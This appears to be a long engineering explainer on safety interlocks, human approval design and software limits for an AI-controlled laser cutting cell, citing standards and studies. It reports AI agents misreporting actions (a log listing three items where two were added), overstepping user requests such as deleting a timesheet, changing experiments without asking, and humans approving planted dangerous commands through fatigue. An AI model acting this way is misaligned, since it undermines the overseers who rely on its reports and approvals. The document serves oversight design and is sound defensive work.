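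The 2024 edition of ISO 14119 added Type 5, which covers trapped-key systems. In these systems, turning off the laser's isolator releases a key, and only that key opens the door. The door lock then holds the key until someone shuts the door. *The New Edition of ISO 14119*, a page from Fortress Safety, which makes these systems, describes the principle as enforcing a fixed order of operations.

A trapped key can also represent a person's consent. An ISO standard defines a personnel key as a key that a person keeps to prevent a hazard such as an unexpected start. If a technician takes it into the cell, nobody outside can restore the power. The standard also describes a lock that releases its key only after a set time. This gives a capacitor bank time to discharge, but doesn't prove that it has discharged.

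### Relays, safety controllers or trapped keys

The logic between the inputs and the contactors can be implemented with relay wiring, a set of keys, or a program on a safety controller, which is an industrial computer with duplicated, self-checking hardware.

| | Hard-wired relays | Programmable safety controller | Trapped keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it makes easy | A few fixed conditions that an electrician can trace on one drawing | Many doors, several operating modes, timed sequences and clear fault messages | A fixed order of steps at places far apart, with little wiring |
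| What it costs | Rewiring for every change, and a crowded cabinet as conditions multiply | Programming, testing and control of program versions | Walking time on every cycle, and strict control of spare keys |
| What software it contains | None in plain relays; firmware in many packaged safety relays | Firmware and a safety program | None in mechanical locks; some in electronic ones |

Trapped keys would be too slow for confirming each sheet. The cell processes 96 sheets in a 16-hour day, so at 30 seconds per key transfer the operator would lose 48 minutes. Keys make more sense for maintenance, which is infrequent and keeps someone inside the cell for longer.

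The choice between relays and a controller depends mainly on the number of conditions. The diagram of a relay circuit for one door, one emergency stop and one button fits on a page. A cell with four doors and three modes would need so many relays that wiring mistakes could become a greater danger than programming errors.

Those programming errors still matter. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in normal software and two or three in well-written software. At the lower rate, a 400-line safety program would contain about one error. That error might be harmless, and safety programs get more testing than most, but two processors running the same program can both make the same mistake. Anyone who can change the program can change the logic, whereas changing the logic of a relay circuit requires rewiring it by hand.

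Some manufacturers are moving towards far more software. In June 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which puts AI computing and safety functions on one platform. It builds on NVIDIA's vehicle work, which has produced more than 7 million lines of safety-assessed code in total, though no single robot's safety function runs all of them. Such a platform may be necessary for a robot that works among people without a fence, and outside bodies have assessed parts of it. For the laser button, it would add complexity and put the permission on the same platform as the AI. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of the standard has no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

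A relay circuit is therefore the better choice for the laser cell.

### Circuit categories

ISO 13849-1 sorts safety circuits into five categories according to what happens when a part fails.

| Category | Structure | Effect of one dangerous fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel that follows basic engineering rules | Can disable the safety function | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | Can disable it, but less often | c |
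| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | Can disable it until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels | The function still works, but some faults stay hidden and can add up | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels with very good fault detection | The function still works, and the circuit finds the fault by the next demand or tolerates several | e |

A well-tried component has a long record in similar uses, or its maker has shown that it suits safety work. The standard does not count complex electronics such as microprocessors as well-tried, so an interlock that runs on a computer cannot reach category 1, however reliable the computer is.

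In category 2, tests must run at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act, or immediately when it has to act and fast enough to prevent harm. DGUV adds that under the 2023 edition, designers assign a category to each subsystem, such as the door switches or the pair of contactors, and no longer to the whole chain.

### The reliability of the laser cell's contactors

The category describes the structure. To find the performance level, the designer also needs the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD), the diagnostic coverage and a check on common-cause failures.

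MTTFD is a statistical average for one channel, in years. For parts that wear out through use, manufacturers usually give a B10D value, the number of operations by which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. Hauke and colleagues list a typical value of 1,300,000 for contactors at their nominal load. An older edition of the standard allowed 2,000,000, on the assumption that half of all failures were dangerous. The 2015 edition raised that share to three quarters.

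If the operator confirms one sheet every ten minutes, 16 hours a day and 240 days a year, each contactor operates

*n* = 6 × 16 × 240 = 23,040 times a year

and 10% of such contactors would have failed dangerously after

T10D = B10D / *n* = 1,300,000 / 23,040 ≈ 56 years

The standard then assumes a constant failure rate, so the share that has failed by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/MTTFD). Setting this share to 10% at T10D gives MTTFD = T10D / 0.105. The standard rounds 0.105 to 0.1:

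MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × *n*) = 1,300,000 / 2,304 ≈ 564 years

The figure of 564 years means that in a group of 564 contactors, about one would fail dangerously per year, as long as the owner replaces them before they wear out. No single contactor will last that long. The method assumes a service life of 20 years, and any part whose T10D is shorter needs replacing sooner.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit detects:

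DC = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

The standard calls coverage low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. Hauke and colleagues credit a contactor with 99% coverage when the circuit reads back its mirror contact. Average coverage gives more weight to parts with a shorter MTTFD. In one of their examples, a contactor with 99% coverage and an MTTFD of 473 years shares a subsystem with a drive that has 60% coverage and an MTTFD of 20 years. The average coverage is 62%.

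The standard combines these values in a chart. It rates an MTTFD of 30 years or more as high, but caps the value at 100 years, or 2,500 years in category 4. Two contactors with an MTTFD of 564 years, 99% coverage and adequate protection against common causes meet category 4 and reach PL e on the chart.

A single contactor without tests would do much worse. A year has 8,760 hours, so an MTTFD of 564 years corresponds to 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which would be PL d. But the 100-year cap on MTTFD raises the rate to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is PL c. The cap prevents designers from relying on one very good component where a second channel is necessary.

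These values come from the 2015 edition. The 2023 edition keeps the chart. According to IBF Solutions, the 2015 edition stops giving a presumption of conformity with European law on 15 May 2027. In 2026, ISO published a technical report with more detailed models for one- and two-channel circuits.

### Common-cause failure

Two contactors protect people only if they don't fail together. Coolant dripping into the cabinet could disable both, and a damaged cable could connect both coils to the same live wire. The standard represents this with a factor β, the share of dangerous failures that affect both channels at once.

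Nobody can measure β directly for a new circuit, so the designer uses a checklist worth 100 points:

- Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference: 25
- Different technologies or designs in the two channels: 20
- Physical separation of the signal paths: 15
- Protection against overload: 15
- Protection against other environmental conditions: 10
- Well-tried components, failure analysis and staff training: 5 each

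A circuit needs 65 points, and the chart then uses a β of 2%. Two identical contactors can reach exactly 65 with separate cables, overvoltage protection and a suitable cabinet. Using two different models would add 20 points and protect against a bad production batch. Hauke and colleagues warn that a β of 10% or more removes almost all the benefit of the second channel.

With good monitoring, common causes account for most of the remaining risk. A rough failure rate for the pair is therefore

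β / MTTFD = 0.02 / (564 × 8,760) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The button needs more attention than the contactors. Its typical B10D is 1,000,000 cycles if its contacts switch at most a tenth of their maximum load, but 100,000 under the standard's ordinary sizing rule.

| Part | MTTFD per channel | T10D | Rough failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contactors | 564 years | 56 years | 0.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
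| Two button contacts, very light load | 434 years | 43 years | 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two button contacts, ordinary sizing | 43 years | 4.3 years | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

One of the guide's examples uses a safety relay with a rate of 0.2 × 10⁻⁸. Adding this to the rates for the contactors and the lightly loaded button gives a total of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. With the ordinary button, the total is 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. Both totals are within PL e, but the workshop would have to replace the ordinary button every four years, which is easy to forget while it still seems to work.

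### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which are unrelated to the circuit categories above.

- **Category 0:** The machine loses power immediately and coasts or relies on brakes.
- **Category 1:** The machine brakes under control with the power on, then loses power.
- **Category 2:** The machine brakes under control and keeps its power, so the motors can hold their position.

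An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. In the laser cell, the beam should stop in category 0 because it has no moving mass to brake, so there is no reason to delay. The arm should normally stop in category 1, because a heavy arm that loses motor power at full speed may travel further than one that brakes under control.

A category 1 stop depends on braking that might fail. In a printing press described by Hauke and colleagues, two controllers monitor the machine through separate speed sensors as it slows down. They remove the motor's torque at standstill, or earlier if they detect a fault.

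### When someone withdraws permission partway through

The right way to stop also depends on why the machine has lost permission to run. If someone opens the door, the beam has to go off immediately. If the operator notices that the wrong job is running, there may be no danger to anyone, and an abrupt stop can make things worse. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) distinguishes withdrawn authority from a hazard or fault, since a robot's action may be safe even when it no longer has anyone's approval.

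The laser cell can have a cancel button as well as an emergency stop. Pressing the cancel button tells the control system to begin an approved exit, a short sequence that leaves the machine and the work in an acceptable condition. It also starts a hardware timer that removes the power after a few seconds, whether or not the exit has finished. The control system cannot use this time to continue the job. Opening the door or pressing the emergency stop removes the power without waiting for the timer.

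The values in this table are illustrative.

| Action | Problem with cutting all power at once | Approved exit | Time before hardware removes power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser cut | The arm coasts, and a nearly severed part may drop if the clamps open | Beam off, arm brakes, clamps stay shut | Beam: none; arm: 1 second |
| Arc weld | The end of the weld can form a crater and crack as it cools | Current falls gradually while filler metal fills the crater | 2 seconds |
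| Lift | The load falls if only the motor was holding it, or swings if the brake grabs | Hoist slows down and the brake closes | 1.5 seconds |

A grace period lets the machine do more irreversible work, so each one needs a reason. Two more seconds of welding can save a joint, but a laser cutter would only cut a longer slot in that time.

The lift is harder to make safe, because a suspended load still endangers anyone below even when the brake is closed. Lowering it automatically could be worse if the AI controller chose the wrong landing place. A person should therefore lower the load, using a control that works only while held.

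### Defining exit states in advance

After an operator withdraws permission, the AI controller should not invent an exit, since the operator may have cancelled because the controller's plan was wrong. The designer defines a few exits beforehand and stores them in the control system, where the AI controller cannot edit them. Anyone who confirms a job therefore also approves its exit.

According to DGUV, the 2023 edition requires a detailed specification for each safety function, including the event that triggers it, the reaction, the permitted response time and the conditions for restarting. The same format works for an exit. For the arc weld it could look like this:

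- **Trigger:** The operator presses cancel during a weld.
- **Reaction:** The welding current falls to zero in 1.5 seconds, then the torch moves away. The clamps stay shut.
- **Time limit:** The contactors open after 2 seconds.
- **Loss of mains power:** The arc stops immediately, and springs keep the clamps shut.
- **Priority:** The door and the emergency stop override the exit.
- **Restart:** Someone inspects the joint, and the operator confirms a new plan.

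Machines may already have suitable exits. Gill-Lakhowal lists the positions valves take when power fails, existing safety functions, and PackML, a set of standard machine states from the packaging industry, but advises engineers to check which situations each one covers.

That advice matters for PackML's "Suspended" state. In the OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*, a machine first completes all the steps needed to suspend, which is how an exit should work. But the state is meant for outside conditions such as a blocked conveyor, and the machine typically resumes without an operator once they clear. If the control system used this state when someone withdrew permission, it could restart an irreversible cut without a new confirmation. Withdrawing permission should instead stop the machine, open the contactors and cancel the old confirmation.

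The engineer also needs to know how long the withdrawal takes to reach the machine. If the relay and contactors together need 100 milliseconds to open, a laser cutting at 100 millimetres per second cuts another 10 millimetres. Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting this delay, along with who approved the exit and what authority existed throughout the action.

A detonation or a capacitor discharge cannot be stopped once it begins. The specification should explicitly mark the point at which it begins and put the last chance to withdraw permission before that point.

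## Designing the human approval: one person or two

The circuit in the laser cell can detect that someone pressed and released a button while the door was shut, but not whether they knew what the laser was about to do. Their knowledge depends on what they see before pressing and on exactly what the press permits.

### What a valid confirmation needs

A confirmation protects against a wrong plan only if it meets five conditions. It must come from a control that the AI controller cannot operate, and the person giving it must see information that the AI controller did not write. It must also apply to one exact command in one state of the machine, work only once, and expire.

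The first condition has a formal basis. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) proves that an approval scheme can guarantee a person's consent only if it includes a trusted entity outside the AI's control. In the laser cell, that entity is the wired button. If the workshop replaced it with a button on a networked touchscreen, a software fault could produce the same signal as a press and close the contactors with nobody at the fence. The AI controller also commands an arm, so the button has to be out of the arm's reach.

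The display matters because a summary written by the AI controller repeats the controller's mistakes. If the controller misreads a drawing and plans a mirror image of the bracket, its summary will still read "cut bracket to drawing", so the operator approves a right-handed bracket and the laser cuts a left-handed one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case of this from a study of people using an AI agent that operates a web browser. The agent's log showed three items in a food order, and the participant believed it, although the browser had added only two.

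Showing the raw command is no better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents working with files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do. The equivalent in the laser cell would be showing the approver a page of machine code.

A separate computer can instead read the program back from the control system and draw the path over a picture from its own camera, next to the customer's drawing. A cheaper method is to trace the outline on the steel sheet with a weak visible pointer beam before the main laser has power, so the approver can see if a bracket is mirrored.

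Even a good display may not improve decisions. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the wrong answer. With only 12 participants, the study could not rule out a moderate benefit.

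An approval also has to lapse when the setup it covered changes. Suppose the operator approves a cut, and a colleague then opens the door to remove an offcut and nudges the sheet 15 millimetres. If the approval still stands, the laser follows the approved path and puts every hole in the wrong place. Opening the door has to cancel the approval, as it does in the relay circuit, and a switch on the clamps should do the same.

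The program can change as well as the sheet. A relay can disconnect the data line from the gateway before the display reads the program and keep it disconnected until the cut ends. If the relay disconnected the line only when the operator pressed the button, a new program could arrive between the reading and the press. A separate wire lets the AI controller stop the machine while the data line is disconnected. Some laboratories tie approval to a command in software, using a token valid only for that command.

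Each approval releases only one sheet, and the relay then drops out. Otherwise, the same approval would also release the next sheet, which might be for a different job in a different steel.

The eight-minute timer described earlier makes the approval expire, but a two-minute cut could still start almost six minutes after the press, when the operator may have walked away, leaving nobody at the fence to cancel it. A second timer can prevent this by removing permission if the laser draws no current within 20 seconds of the press.

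### What each control proves about the person

The type of control determines how much the circuit can infer about whoever operated it.

| Control | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single button, with monitored release | Someone pressed it and let go | Who it was, and where everyone's hands are |
| Two-hand control | One person has both hands on the buttons now | Where other people are |
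| Three-position enabling device | Someone is holding it with a moderate grip now | Whether the planned movement is right |
| Key switch | Someone had the key | Who, unless the workshop controls the key |
| Two-station arming | Two people are present and acting together | Whether either of them checked the job |

Two-hand controls come from presses, where the operator's own fingers are at risk. ISO 13851 (ISO, 2019) distinguishes three types of two-hand control, and ISO confirmed the standard as current in 2024. According to a checklist from the International Social Security Association (ISSA, 2020), all three types require both hands and end the output signal when the operator lets go, but only Type III always requires the operator to press both buttons together.

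Axelent, which makes machine guards, says the operator of a Type III control must push both buttons within 0.5 seconds of each other. The operator must also release both buttons before starting again. Without the time limit, someone could tape one button down and run the machine with one hand while the other was under the press.

The buttons also have to be far enough from the danger that a hand cannot reach it before the machine stops. Engineers conventionally assume a hand speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a press that takes 0.3 seconds to stop needs a distance of at least 0.48 metres, plus a margin. In the laser cell, a two-hand control would suit closing the clamps, which takes a moment and can crush a finger, but not a seven-minute cut, because an operator who has to hold two buttons for that long will look for a way to wedge them down.

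An enabling device is a grip or switch that a technician carries into the cell. It gives permission only while held in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard removes permission, because a frightened person may do either. After a hard squeeze, permission must not return as the switch passes back through the middle, so the technician has to release it fully first. The device does not start anything. It shows that the person closest to the hazard is able to hold it, so it suits slow arm movements during setup. ISO's standard for two-hand controls does not cover enabling devices.

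A key switch restricts who can give permission only while the workshop controls the key. If the key stays in the switch all week, anyone who can reach the switch can give permission.

Two-station arming requires two people to act at the same time at controls that one person cannot reach together. If the stations are six metres apart and the window is one second, nobody can run from one to the other in time. This proves only that two people were present, because a supervisor can still turn a key when a colleague nods, without having seen the drawing.

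### How often one person catches a bad request

People checking a machine's proposals tend to accept them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Repeated approval requests also cause approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify this fatigue as a core vulnerability, because people who get used to confirmation prompts begin to approve without scrutiny.

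Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent test of human approval, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission for each command. Partway through the session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

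These figures are probably too pessimistic for a machine shop. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The decline over a session may partly be a selection effect, since the people who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. A workshop that assumes its operator will catch nine bad plans in ten still needs some evidence for that assumption.

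Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use people reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must come from people who changed their minds rather than found an error, but the difference still supports using one confirmation per sheet.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) simulated a day of 18 agent actions on everyday tasks such as email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

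Another 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Overall, 60% of such actions went ahead. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than the gap suggests. Still, the result gives a workshop no reason to expect that writing rules in advance will make the operator stricter when approving actions.

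Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue could do to a reviewer. In one version the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (requests − 25))

On this curve, an operator who confirms 40 sheets in a shift ends at 70%, while one who confirms individual cuts reaches the 20% floor after 65 cuts, before finishing the first 200-cut sheet. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Turan chose the curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so the simulation shows that more confirmations can make a system less safe, but not how many it takes before safety starts to fall.

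Asking the operator for more than a yes or no can help. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that a person who can only say "proceed" or "halt" is especially prone to automation bias and fatigue, and may lack the courage to halt. The laser operator could instead measure the sheet's thickness and enter it, along with the drawing number from the paper job card, before the display shows the plan. If the entries don't match the program, the button stays disabled. This takes perhaps 15 seconds and requires the operator to look at the actual sheet.

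*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends deliberate friction of this kind, along with rotating reviewers and planting test cases. It is a position paper that applies findings from older automation, so a workshop should treat these measures as likely to help and check them on its own staff.

### Does a second checker help?

Hospitals offer the most evidence, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs before one of them gives the dose. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did some form of double-check for more than 93% of them, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse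 had shared information that could influence the second.

These mandatory checks had no clear effect. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Checks took 6.4 minutes on average. When nurses chose to double-check without having to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. That may be because they checked properly when they had a doubt, or because the doses they chose to check differed in other ways. The study is strong evidence against a primed second check, but it provides almost no evidence about an independent one because it included only 36 independent checks.

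*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient. One of the three was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted two errors. A wrong dose got past 91% of the nurses checking alone and 67% of the pairs checking together. A wrong drug got past 46% of single checkers and none of the pairs.

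The pairs did better than two independent checks would predict. If one nurse misses a wrong drug 46% of the time, two independent nurses should both miss it 21% of the time, but no pair missed it. This is probably because the double-check group handled insulin, which nurses treat with particular care, while the others handled a different drug. The experiment shows that pairs can catch many errors under observation, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the second person.

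In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are lacking but defends independent checks that hospitals use judiciously. That is a reasonable reading of weak evidence, but it depends entirely on independence, which hospitals rarely achieve. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a free colleague hinder double-checking. They also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a drug-safety simulation, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

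One finding goes against the advice to reserve double-checks for the riskiest cases. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked everything. But units with no double-check at all did not differ clearly from those that checked everything, which is hard to explain if the checks were preventing the errors. Units with many errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, or units with targeted checks may report more of their errors.

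Aviation research is closer to the laser cell, because it studies people checking a machine rather than each other. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulator. When the automated aid failed, students who had it performed far worse than those relying on instruments alone. The aid was still useful when it worked. *Automation* also compares flight tasks with and without an aid, and reports that people were right 89% of the time with it and 84% without it, excluding events where the aid failed.

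Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged, and just as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that training cannot prevent the bias in novices or experts. Both findings can be true, because training may reduce the bias without preventing it. A laser operator who approves a wrong plan makes the second kind of error, so training is worth trying.

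Working with a colleague can also make each person less careful. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants who believed that a crewmate was monitoring an automated process in parallel with them cross-checked it significantly less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The effect was smaller in a group that expected feedback on their individual performance.

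### The two-person rule and Sagan's objection

The best-known use of two approvers is for nuclear weapons. The US military's two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or certain critical components. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task, so a guard who doesn't understand the work does not count. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

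The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged the general idea behind such rules in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites. He argued that adding a backup may not improve safety, because one cause can defeat both layers. People may also neglect their own duty when they think somebody else is covering it, or take greater risks because they feel protected.

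An incident three years later, in August 2007, fits the second point. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles and did not. An officer on the aircraft inspected only one of its two missile pylons, the one without nuclear warheads. Nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for about 36 hours.

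One reply is that the two-person rule exists mainly to stop a rogue individual, which it does even if the second person is inattentive. An officer who wants to launch a missile alone still cannot turn both keys. Researchers on high-reliability organisations, such as Todd La Porte, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, reply that redundancy works where an organisation trains people well and rewards them for speaking up. Sagan had already disputed this view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near-accidents in the US nuclear forces. The experiment with individual feedback supports a narrower version of the researchers' view, since people neglected the task less when they expected to be told their own results.

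The first reply is sound for missiles, but it gives little support for a second approver in the laser cell, where an honest mistake is the more likely danger. Sagan's objection applies most strongly when the second approver is there to catch such mistakes.

### The arithmetic of two approvers

Suppose each approver misses 10% of bad requests. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad requests, a tenth of what one approver would miss alone.

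Now suppose that 30% of each person's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading drawing that both of them use. The same method applies as for the two contactors. Let *m* be the share of bad requests that one approver misses and β the share of those misses with a common cause. Then approximately

both miss = β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)²

With *m* = 0.1 and β = 0.3, shared misses come to 3% and coincidental ones to 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49%, for a total of about 3.5%. The second approver still cuts misses by almost two thirds.

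| Share of misses with a common cause | Bad requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% |

Two people with the same training who look at the same screen will have a β far above the 2% assumed for the contactors.

Neglect also raises *m*, the share each approver misses. If each misses 20% instead of 10%, with β still at 30%, the pair misses 8%. At 24% each, the pair misses 10%, and the workshop is paying two people to catch no more than one attentive person would.

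The formula also shows that a second approver helps little when each one misses most dangerous requests. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of them, and independent pairs of people with that miss rate would still miss about 75%. Cutting the number of prompts or improving the display is likely to help more than adding a second approver like the first.

Two approvers also reject more good plans than one. If each wrongly rejects 2% of good plans, one or the other will reject about 4%.

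### When two approvers are worth the delay

The earlier cost comparison can also show whether a second approver is worth paying for. It assumes that one plan in 500 is wrong and that the operator catches half of those. Adding a second approver of the same ability, with a β of 30%, cuts the share of wrong plans that get through from 50% to about 27%. For the structural part worth €200,000, this saves an average of €91 per plan, enough to pay for an hour and a half of a supervisor's time at €60 an hour. For a €400 sheet, it saves 18 cents, enough for 11 seconds.

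How often a job comes up matters as well as its value. If a second check took the 6.4 minutes that Westbrook and colleagues measured, checking all 96 sheets in a 16-hour day would take more than ten hours. The supervisor would also become as tired of the task as the operator. Two approvers therefore suit jobs that come up a few times a week and cannot be repeated.

A second approver is worth the money only if the second check is independent. For the structural part, the supervisor should get the drawing from the design office and not from the operator, measure the part, and decide before learning the operator's decision. Each can then press a button at a separate station, with the buttons' contacts wired in series, so that either person can refuse without arguing with the other. The workshop should record decisions by name and tell each person about their own misses. It should also choose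 a second approver who isn't afraid to contradict the first.

Planted errors, suggested earlier for testing one operator, can also show whether two operators make mistakes independently. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, calls for testing the person and the AI as a joint system. With the laser disabled, the workshop can give both approvers the same 100 wrong plans over several months. If each misses ten and the same four get past both, β is a little over a third. If the same nine get past both, the second approver adds almost nothing, and a different source of information would help more than a third person.

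The machine must also be able to wait safely for the second approval. A sheet of steel on a table can stay there until the supervisor comes back from lunch, but a load hanging from a hoist cannot. If leaving the load in the air is dangerous, the second approval should come before the lift begins.

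## Software limits between the AI and the interlock

The interlock in the laser cell can keep the beam off, but it cannot check a cutting plan. Once the operator confirms, the contactors close the same way for a 2 kW cut through thin sheet as for a 6 kW cut through a clamp. The gateway between the AI controller and the machine can check each plan's power and cutting path, and reject the second plan before anyone has to review it.

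This leaves fewer wrong plans for the operator to catch. In the earlier example, one plan in 500 is wrong and the operator catches half of those, so the laser makes one wrong cut per 1,000 plans. If the gateway first rejects 80% of the wrong plans, that falls to one in 5,000. The real gain is probably smaller, because the errors that pass the gateway may also be the hardest for a person to spot.

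A gateway can combine several checks:

| Check | Example in the laser cell |
|---|---|
| High-level commands | The AI controller can request "park the head" but cannot drive individual motors |
| Value limits | The gateway rejects a laser power above 4 kW for thin sheet |
| Rate limits | It rejects a second plan within ten seconds of the first |
| Forbidden combinations | It rejects "beam on" while the nitrogen is off |
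| Simulation | It calculates the whole path in advance and rejects a plan that crosses a clamp |
| Refusal by default | It rejects any command that nobody has listed as allowed |

Value limits are easy to write and can apply to every command as it reaches the machine. Simulation takes more work, but it covers a whole sequence, so it can catch ten small movements that together carry the head onto the wrong part. Refusal by default permits only listed commands, so it blocks those that nobody thought of, which a list of banned commands would let through.

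The checks should run in fixed code, so that the same command in the same state always gets the same answer. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) tested this arrangement on five synthetic plant scenarios. Language models proposed actions, and fixed programs compared each proposal with the plant's piping diagram and a list of forbidden actions. The models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs. The checks caught every invalid proposal of the kinds they covered, including those in a separate set of 43 test proposals, but an error that no rule covers would still pass.

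### Limits in the driver

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, released as a research preview on 27 August 2026, puts the limits in the driver, the program that translates commands for a particular device. According to *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026), the standard works with any large language model and builds on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to software tools.

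The driver accepts simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Users describe the device in plain language, in writing or by answering an AI agent's questions, and the driver turns the description into a reference file. According to Anthropic, this file lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. At the Janelia research campus, a limit on laser power prevents an agent from accidentally bleaching a microscope sample, according to the elmerdata.ai blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*

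For long or fast jobs, the agent can write a series of driver commands into a code file that runs without the model. A safety instruction in the model's prompt has no effect on that file while it runs, but a limit in the driver still applies.

The best-documented pilot comes from QuEra, whose quantum computers need lasers held at exact frequencies. *Holding the Light* (QuEra, 2026) describes how an AI agent, working on about $0.7 million of equipment, developed a program that restores the frequency after a disturbance. The program succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. An earlier handwritten script had succeeded 58% of the time, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, noze's review of the partners' reports. The finished program is a fixed script that runs without AI. QuEra reports that the standard enforces device bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of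 the model.

In a related task, the agent tuned the laser by testing about 12,500 settings. Whenever a setting made the laser lose its frequency, the system detected the loss and reversed the change. Trial and error works for a laser that recovers in seconds, but a cutter would ruin a sheet with each failed attempt.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but six is a small number of tests. A system that missed a third of such faults would still block all six about 9% of the time.

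The pilots also showed that device limits cannot stop an AI from misdiagnosing a fault. At Genentech, bubbles in a protein solution caused errors that Anthropic's model Claude treated as a software problem. It retried in the same well with different settings, which made more bubbles, until researchers explained the cause. Each attempt could be within the machine's limits and still make the sample worse. An AI controller that misreads an incomplete laser cut could do similar damage by repeating the cut at a permitted power and speed.

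Limits that protect equipment still leave the agent free to change the work. In the Carnegie Mellon pilot, the agent discarded a plate with poor results and halved the highest concentration on the next one without asking anyone. The researchers designed the workflow to allow this, but as elmerdata.ai points out, their published account does not explain how they decided which changes the agent could make by itself.

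At QuEra, by contrast, the agent often waited for approval before steps it judged slightly risky, so some experiments stood idle all night. That caution came from the model, and another model might not show it.

The standard does not yet work with equipment that lacks a programming interface. Anthropic is still developing safety evaluations with its partners. At the end of August, noze found no public specification, conformance tests or written security model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* asks how organisations will authenticate agents and restrict their permissions. It also notes that the published results come from Anthropic and the preview's participants.

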